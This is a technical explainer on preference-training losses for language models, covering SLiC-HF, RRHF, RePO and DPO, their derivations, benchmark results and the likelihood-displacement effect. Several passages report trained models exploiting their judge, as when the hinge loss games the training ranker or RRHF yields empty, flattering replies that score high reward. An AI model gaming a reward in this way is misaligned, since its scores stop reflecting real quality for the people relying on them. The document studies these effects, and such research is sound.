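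### Where the pairs come from

SLiC-HF has two forms. In the *sample-and-rank* form, the SFT model generates eight answers to each prompt, and a ranker trained on human comparisons puts them through a knockout tournament. The ranker takes the prompt and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". The tournament has seven matches, and each match gives one training pair.

Unlike a reward model, the ranker performs the same kind of task as the people who gave the feedback. It correctly predicted 73.2% of held-out human choices, about two percentage points more than a reward model of the same size.

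This form doesn't save much sampling. Zhao and colleagues count 800,000 sampled answers for it and a million for the PPO run they compared it with. But all the sampling and ranking can be done before training begins.

The *direct* form skips the sampling and the ranker and applies the loss to the original human comparisons, even though other models generated the answers. It is almost as simple to set up as SFT, but while the loss fell as expected, the summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this happened because the policy was trained on text unlike anything it would generate.

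The form of the loss suggests why training on unfamiliar text could make summaries longer. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer usually has a much lower total than a short one. If labellers preferred the longer summary, its log-probability minus that of the shorter one may start dozens of nats below the margin. Training can easily reduce this shortfall by making the model less likely to stop, which lowers the probability of the short summary and raises that of the long one. The preferred summaries seem to have been long, because SFT on them alone raised the average output from 23.6 words to 31.2. Two samples from the policy are likely to be closer in length and probability, so training can reach the margin sooner, and the hinge loss then becomes zero. This probably explains only part of the increase in length, since the sample-and-rank form also lengthened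 the summaries before it settled.

### The summarisation experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF in 2023 on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. The summariser was a T5 model with 770 million parameters and the ranker had 11 billion, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The win rate is the share of posts for which the ranker preferred the model's summary to the reference.

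| Method | Average words | Win rate over references |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| Further SFT on the answers people preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| Further SFT on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | 38.0 | 86.21% |

SLiC-HF and filtered fine-tuning can be compared fairly directly because both started from the same model and used the same ranker and number of samples. Filtered fine-tuning trained on the winner of each tournament, while SLiC-HF learned from all seven matches. Also using the winner as the target of SLiC-HF's SFT term brought no further gain (85.51%).

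The size of the lead is less certain. The ranker that judged the summaries had also labelled the training pairs, so a policy could score well by learning what that particular ranker rates highly. The winning summaries were also about ten words longer than those from filtered fine-tuning.

Human raters nevertheless agreed on the order. They saw four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose SLiC-HF's as the best 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the SFT and filtered models' 5% each. SLiC-HF also beat both models when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length.

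The evidence that SLiC-HF beats PPO is weaker. Raters preferred its summaries to those of an earlier 6-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%, and the SFT models that the two methods started from were about equally good. But SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, averaging 36.9 words to PPO's 33.0, and the two models did about equally well when length was controlled. When a reward model replaced the pairwise ranker, the lead shrank to 56% against 44%, which was not statistically significant. The better ranker may therefore have contributed as much to the lead as the loss did. Still, SLiC-HF matched PPO with a summariser about an eighth of the size, which was a good result for such a simple method.

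Liu, Zhao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SLiC-HF, later repeated the comparison with a separate judge, PaLM 2-L, and added a dialogue task. They tested a version of SLiC without the SFT term.

| Method | Summaries, training ranker | Summaries, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 74.8% | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| SLiC, direct | 86.9% | 60.5% | 15.7% |
| SLiC, sample and rank | 90.2% | 67.3% | 30.7% |
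| DPO on the human pairs | 84.4% | 67.7% | 24.0% |

SLiC beat filtered fine-tuning on both tasks when trained on sampled pairs, but did worse than filtering on dialogue when trained on human pairs. Learning from rejected answers therefore doesn't always help when the answers come from another source. On summaries, direct SLiC also scored higher than DPO with the training ranker but seven points lower with PaLM 2-L. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the hinge loss was exploiting the ranker.

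### Ranking several answers at once

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, published a similar method a month before SLiC-HF. Theirs scores each answer by its average log-probability per token,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

and then penalises every pair in the wrong order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\, p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

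Here $r_i$ is the reward model's score for answer $i$, and $y_{\text{best}}$ is the answer with the highest score. The answers can come from the policy, from other models or from people. The main experiments used six answers per prompt, four sampled from the model and two from the dataset, which gives up to 15 pairs.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens changes which pairs count as wrongly ordered. Suppose the preferred answer has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −66, and the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30. SLiC-HF uses the totals, so the preferred answer trails by 36 and the loss is large. RRHF uses the per-token averages, −1.1 and −1.5, so the order is already correct and the ranking loss is zero. RRHF also has no margin, which Yuan and colleagues dropped because it took time to tune and the results were good without it. A tie therefore adds no ranking loss,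 and only the SFT term continues to raise the best answer's probability.

RRHF raised the average reward of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, from −1.18 to −1.03 on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. PPO also reached −1.03, and RRHF reached −0.96 with a different way of sampling. In human comparisons with PPO, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. Without the ranking term, the reward was −1.14, so most of the improvement came from comparing answers rather than from copying the best one.

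RRHF also brought the model's probabilities closer to human preferences, which PPO hardly did. Before training, Alpaca assigned a higher per-token probability to the answer people preferred in 45% of test pairs. This rose to 46% after PPO and 62% after RRHF. PPO can thus improve a model's writing without making its probabilities a useful measure of quality.

A fixed set of answers limits how much RRHF can improve a model. In one run, the trained model's average reward was −1.02, close to the −0.95 average for the best training answer to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues therefore call RRHF a "best-of-n learner". To raise the reward further, they took fresh samples from the policy every 32 steps. The reward rose to 0.34, but the model had learned to write friendly, empty replies full of thanks and offers of help. A KL penalty fixed this and gave a reward of −0.86, better than PPO's, but it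 brought back the reference model and a coefficient to tune. Training also took about 30 hours instead of four to six. The original method's simplicity therefore depends on sampling all the answers in advance.

SLiC-HF's margin and RRHF's length normalisation also work together. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, combined them and dropped the SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePO}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - (p_w - p_l)\big),$$

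where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the per-token averages for the preferred and rejected answers, and the margin $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and reported win rates adjusted for length.

| Method | Llama 3, 8B | Mistral, 7B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.0% | 19.0% | 48.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
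| RePO | 46.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

SLiC-HF did clearly worse than DPO on two of the three models. RePO also uses a hinge loss but beat DPO on all three, so the hinge itself does not explain SLiC-HF's weaker results. Late in one RePO run, 58% of the training pairs had passed the margin and no longer affected the model. The win rate rose and then fell as Wu and colleagues increased the margin, even though the average gap between preferred and rejected answers kept growing.

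### What the hinge does not specify

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* describes SLiC and RRHF as lacking "theoretical understanding". Both methods use losses chosen to put answers in the right order rather than derived from the RLHF objective, so it is unclear which reward, if any, the trained policy maximises.

Labellers who disagree make the problem visible. Suppose a share $q$ of them, more than half but not all, prefer answer A to answer B, and let $z$ be the log-probability gap in A's favour. For gaps between −1 and 1, the average SLiC-HF hinge loss with $\delta = 1$ is

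$$q(1 - z) + (1-q)(1 + z) = 1 - (2q-1)\,z.$$

This loss falls until $z = 1$ and then rises, so the best gap for this pair is 1 whether 60% or 95% of people prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those majorities correspond to reward gaps of 0.41 and 2.94, so the hinge loss preserves which response is preferred but not how strongly.

The original loss also doesn't account for how likely the answers initially were. Suppose the SFT model makes B five nats more likely than A because B uses more common phrases, but people slightly prefer A. SLiC-HF would train the model to make A one nat more likely than B, a shift of six nats. RLHF would balance the small gain in reward against the penalty for moving that far from the reference model.

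The second fault, the missing link to a reward, can be fixed simply by measuring each log-probability relative to the reference model's. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that minimising the resulting loss gives the RLHF-optimal policy for a reward function that minimises the same hinge loss on the same comparisons. Because that reward is fitted with a hinge loss, it still doesn't recover the strength of people's preferences.

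The correction also improved results. With the human pairs, it raised the hinge loss's win rate, as judged by PaLM 2-L, from 60.5% to 66.6% on summaries and from 15.7% to 22.9% in dialogue. Both rates were within about a point of those for DPO, which applies a logistic loss to the same corrected gap. Tang and colleagues likewise found that hinge, logistic and several other losses reached similar peak quality on summarisation, and that the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss.

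The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls SLiC-HF the first modern method of its kind but says it "did not catch on". The hinge loss is still used, mostly in its corrected form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents that form under the name SLiC-HF, as an option in the DPO trainer of TRL, a software library for training language models.

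## How does direct preference optimisation reach the RLHF solution without RL?

The hinge loss puts answers in the right order but does not specify which reward the trained policy maximises. Rafailov and colleagues instead derived the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss from the RLHF objective. The exact solution to that objective contains a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute. The sum cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so the DPO loss does not include it.

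### The policy that RLHF searches for

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\right].$$

Suppose for now that the reward $r$ is known and that $\pi$ can be any distribution over answers. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

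Dividing by $Z(x)$, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Put this in place of $r$ in the objective, and the reference terms cancel, leaving

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

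$Z(x)$ depends on the reward and the reference model but not on $\pi$, so the policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Here is the formula at work on a prompt with three possible answers and $\beta = 0.5$:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
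| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$ | 3.69 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimal probability | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The third row adds up to $Z = 4.19$, and dividing by it gives the last row. B and C have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 2. The optimal policy scores 0.72 on the objective, and the reference model scores 0.50. A policy that always gave answer A would score 0.65, less than the optimal policy, because the larger penalty for moving further from the reference outweighs the extra reward. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, A would get almost all the probability.

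This result was known before DPO, but it is hard to use directly. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, and a language model has far too many to compute it exactly. Even estimating it takes a lot of compute.

### Why the sum cancels

The rearranged formula splits the reward into two parts. One is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the optimal policy to the reference. The other, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the example, A's reward of 1 is 0.28 plus 0.72, and B's reward of 0 is −0.72 plus 0.72.

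The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the common part drops out:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h^*(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This equation links human choices directly to the optimal policy. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, but the trainer can put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place. The scaled log ratio then becomes the *implicit reward*

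$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

which the policy and the reference model determine between them. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, so the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

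The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the separate network's score $r_\phi$. Fitting this reward to the comparisons also produces the policy that is optimal for it, so no reinforcement learning step is needed.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 nats and lowered the rejected answer's by 5. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, a margin of 0.7. The policy therefore implies a 67% chance that a labeller picks the preferred answer, and the loss is $-\ln 0.67$, or about 0.40. Before training, the policy equals the reference, every margin is zero, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

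To compute the loss, the trainer runs both answers through the policy and the reference model and adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens. Because the answers are already written, each model can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel, as in SFT. DPO drops two of the four networks in classic RLHF, the reward model and the value network. Because the reference model is frozen, the trainer can also record its log-probabilities in advance and then unload it.

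Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL constraint enters the loss only through the reference model. No part of the loss measures the KL divergence.

### What each update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

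The second bracket pushes the likelihood of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, as SLiC-HF's hinge loss does. DPO differs in the weight in front of the bracket, which depends on how well the implicit reward already ranks the pair.

| Preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's | Weight |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 |

A pair gets nearly the full weight when the implicit reward gives a much higher score to the dispreferred response, and has little effect when the preferred response scores much higher. The hinge loss does not vary the weight gradually in this way.

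$\beta$ also controls how far the policy moves before the weight becomes small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability gap between the two answers has to grow by 30 nats from its starting value before the weight falls to 0.05. At $\beta = 0.5$, 6 nats are enough, so the updates become small while the policy is still much closer to the reference.

The reference model appears in the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, every pair counts equally throughout training, and because a log-probability has no lower limit, the loss can always be reduced by making the rejected answer less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried this unweighted version, which they call unlikelihood, on Reddit summaries, and the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They kept it as a baseline only for their simplest task. DPO's weight prevents this by shrinking as the gap widens,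 but it controls only the gap, so the preferred answer can still become less likely.

### Can the implicit reward express every preference?

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, even though a language model's probabilities must add up to 1. That term affects neither the preferences between responses to the same prompt nor the optimal policy.

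Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same human choices, because these depend only on the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt. They also have the same optimal policy, because the extra amount cancels against $Z(x)$. The theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. It requires only that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, as ordinary language models do.

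The proof is to subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class. By the rearranged formula, the result has the required form. In the example, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 become 0.28, −0.72 and −0.72. No other member of the class has this form, because any other shift would give probabilities that don't add up to 1.

The subtracted term also helps explain why PPO can be unstable. Leaving it out doesn't change PPO's best policy but can make the gradient much noisier. PPO therefore has to estimate something like this term, usually with a value network, whereas DPO's reward already includes the correction.

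### When DPO and RLHF agree

The theorem is about which rewards a policy can express in principle. Whether DPO reaches the RLHF solution depends on the preferences, the data, the model and the optimisation.

The cancellation relies on preferences following the Bradley-Terry model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states formally that, under this assumption, learning the optimal policy is equivalent to learning the true preferences. Standard RLHF makes the same assumption when it fits a reward model, so neither method has an advantage here.

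The comparisons also have to cover the answers that the policy might give. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small counterexample in which the reference model gives answers A and B with probability one half each and never gives C. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beats B. The policy can reduce the DPO loss to zero by never giving B, however it divides the probability between A and C. It could give C 90% of the time, though nobody has rated C. RLHF can't do this, because the KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives an answer that the reference never gives.

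Real language models don't assign a probability of exactly zero, but a milder version of the problem remains. A reward model has no data on C either, but RLHF samples from the policy during training, so the penalty accounts for any drift towards C. DPO uses only the answers in the dataset.

A more basic assumption is that the policy can be any distribution. A real network has a limited number of parameters, and changing one answer's probability changes others too. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. DPO can go wrong in this way even with unlimited, noise-free data.

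Their example has three answers and a policy with one parameter $\theta$, which makes the probabilities of A, B and C proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The policy can therefore raise A's probability only by lowering B's. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and $\beta = 1$. People prefer A to C, so DPO raises $\theta$ to about 1, which makes B, the best answer, less likely.

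| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In this example, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. A separate reward model can give each answer its own score, so with enough data it learns from the few comparisons with B that B is best. The policy optimiser then moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction from DPO. A large language model is far more flexible than the policy in this example. The example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice, but it does show that more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

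Limited model flexibility can also put RLHF at a disadvantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares RLHF and DPO under exact optimisation, where data is unlimited and each loss is perfectly minimised.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
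| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model is too simple, RLHF optimises the wrong target, a problem DPO avoids by learning directly from the comparisons. But DPO may miss the best available policy when the policy model is too simple, whereas RLHF still finds it. The two methods are formally equivalent only when neither model is too simple, and the equivalence also assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum, which no real training run achieves.

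Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition: the RLHF-optimal policy must itself make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. The closed form doesn't guarantee this, because

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

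Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 8 nats more likely than the preferred one, the preferred answer's reward is 0.5 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy reduces the rejected answer's lead by $0.5/0.1 = 5$ nats, which leaves it 3 nats ahead. DPO's loss for the pair can therefore be low while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

This is a useful warning for developers, but it applies to RLHF as well as DPO. The Bradley-Terry model concerns rewards, not the probabilities of answers, so the substitution is valid whichever answer is more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum favours the rejected answer in the same cases. The effect they found results from the KL penalty, which both methods share. Their remedy is to add a constraint to the objective.

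### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, using models with up to 6 billion parameters, so the results are now dated.

The most controlled experiment was writing positive film reviews. GPT-2 large continued the first few words of IMDb reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six preference pairs per opening. They then ran training 22 times with different methods and settings and plotted each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence.

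DPO even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward. The reward model for ordinary PPO was probably poor. Shi and colleagues describe it as relatively weak, since it started from GPT-2 large and saw the data only three times. But a weak reward model can't explain why PPO also lost when it used the true reward. Since both methods have the same optimum, this suggests that PPO was not reaching it.

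For summarisation, the researchers trained GPT-J on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and asked GPT-4 to compare the output with summaries written by people. When the models always chose the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. PPO got much worse as sampling became more random, while DPO was steadier. Further SFT on the preferred summaries hardly helped. The DPO model also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on. It won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO won 26%.

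DPO's lead over PPO was modest and depended on the judge. Human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 preferred them in 54% of cases when the instructions asked for a concise summary, but in 47% when they didn't. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tested a public PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute. DPO matched or beat this substitute, and was the only method to improve on the dataset's preferred answers without sampling 128 responses per prompt.

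GPT-4 was the judge here too, and it made mistakes. In one example, the DPO model was asked for 7 plus 2, answered nine, and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred answer, 11, and called it accurate.

The experiments showed that a simple loss could produce good models with almost no tuning. The researchers used $\beta = 0.1$ for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation, without a serious search for better values. This made DPO attractive to groups that couldn't get PPO to work, and later losses such as IPO, KTO and SimPO build on it. The evidence that DPO was better than well-tuned reinforcement learning was much weaker.

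### Collecting new pairs during training

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by another model. As the policy changes, its own answers look less and less like the ones in the dataset, and the coverage problem grows. *Iterative DPO* addresses this by collecting new pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the loop in its fully online form:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
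2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
5. Go back to step 1.

The scores can also come from a separate model. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), another language model labels the pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version that fits a preference model to the existing human comparisons, then uses it to label everything the policy generates.

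*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that, with exact optimisation, refitting DPO to all the comparisons collected so far gives the same policy each time as refitting a reward model and applying the closed form. But new comparisons can't make up for a policy that is too inflexible. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO ends up no better than the offline version, even with a specially designed sampling method.

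Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often the training answers need to be regenerated. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model and varied how many updates passed before the new weights were copied to the model that writes the answers. For mathematics, a verifier checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. GPT-4 was the judge for AlpacaEval, which they reported as win rates adjusted for length.

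| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, answers from the starting model only | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | Unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Even the offline run learned from Llama's own answers, so the gap between it and the others comes from those answers being out of date, not from another model having written them. Refreshing the answers occasionally was enough to close the gap. On mathematics, the three refreshed versions are within about two points of each other, hardly more than the measurement error.

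The developer must also decide whether to refresh the reference model. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed while training on mathematics, the answers sometimes became drastically shorter and less accurate. But updating the reference weakens the KL constraint. If each round were exact and used the same reward, two rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.25$. In the three-answer example, A's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.88 after the first round and 0.98 after the second. A fixed $\beta$ therefore no longer determines how far the model moves from its starting point.

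Iterative DPO loses DPO's largest efficiency gain because it has to generate text during training. For open-ended tasks, it also needs a reward model or another judge. It still has no value network, and each update needs only two answers per prompt in memory, while GRPO uses the whole group. Refreshing the answers less often recovers some of the lost time. With a refresh every 10 updates, separate hardware can generate and score the answers for all 10 in parallel while training continues.

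## Why can preference training make the preferred answer less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on how far training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 2 nats and the rejected one's falls by 5, the margin is 0.7. If the preferred answer's falls by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 17, the margin is again 0.7, and the loss is the same. But in the second case the model has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer.

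The preferred answer does become less likely in real training runs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Passes through the data | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
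| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

A thousand passes is far more than a normal run uses, but researchers have seen the same pattern in normal runs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied it in detail and used the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even though training reduces the loss. Probabilities add up to 1, so other answers must become more likely. The displacement is harmless if these are about as good as the preferred answer, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

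### How one update can lower both answers

DPO's gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, so it seems odd that both can fall. The reason is that the two answers share the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out what one small step on a single pair does. In terms of log-probabilities, the changes are proportional to

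$$\Delta_w \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much a change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. Suppose $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. The preferred answer changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ and the rejected one by $2 - 5 = -3$. Both fall, but the gap between them widens by 2. In general, the gap widens by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

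The preferred answer becomes less likely only if the two answers' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. Similar answers are common in preference data. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, where the only difference between the two answers is that the preferred one calls Dan "the protagonist".

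The preferred answer's probability may not fall immediately. In a small test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Jian and colleagues saw its log-probability rise slowly at first and then decline, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. Training on other pairs can also make a preferred answer less likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that a single gradient step on one pair made the preferred answer more likely, as intended, but a step on a whole dataset made many preferred answers less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, which let an update for one answer affect others.

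### Where the lost probability goes

The loss doesn't specify where the probability should go. The three-answer example from the previous section, in which DPO may favour an answer that nobody has rated, comes from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, who also found PPO ahead on real benchmarks. If the policy gives the preferred answer A probability $a$ and the rejected answer B probability $b$, the DPO loss there is

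$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

The loss reaches its minimum at $b = 0$ for any positive $a$. A policy that gives A 10% of the time and the unrated answer C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives A. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach through a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by RLHF in this way.

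RLHF rules out this solution by applying its KL penalty to the answers that the policy samples. In a real model the penalty is finite. Suppose the reference gives C a probability of 0.1% and the policy has drifted to 90%. At $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF subtracts $0.1 \times \ln 900$, or 0.68, from the reward each time the policy writes C. DPO never computes this penalty. Even in RLHF, a reward model that wrongly gives C a very high score can still outweigh it.

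Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored some unseen answers too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy.

Disagreement between labellers makes the problem worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, consider a dataset in which one label prefers A to B and another B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also makes them equally likely minimises the loss, even if it gives both almost no probability. They also trained a small network on a single pair of sequences, starting with SFT on the preferred one. DPO, the hinge loss and IPO, which uses a squared loss, all moved substantial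 probability to sequences outside the pair.

In language models, much of the lost probability seems to go to answers that were already likely. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12" from the Qwen model and trained it to prefer five correct ones to five wrong ones. They left the model's single most likely answer out of both sets, and it became more likely anyway. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this "squeezing". A softmax turns scores into probabilities, and lowering one option's score multiplies all the other probabilities by the same factor, so the largest gains the most. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the SFT model. If that model's most likely answer is bad, DPO can make it more likely even if no training pair contains it.

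### When preferring "No" produces "Yes"

Earlier explanations for displacement included limited model capacity, long answers and interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. After a round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts.

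| Model | Trained preference | Largest fall in the preferred token | Notable tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

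The change in the third row is harmless because the model just switched to a different spelling of "yes". In the other rows, the two tokens have similar meanings, and some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

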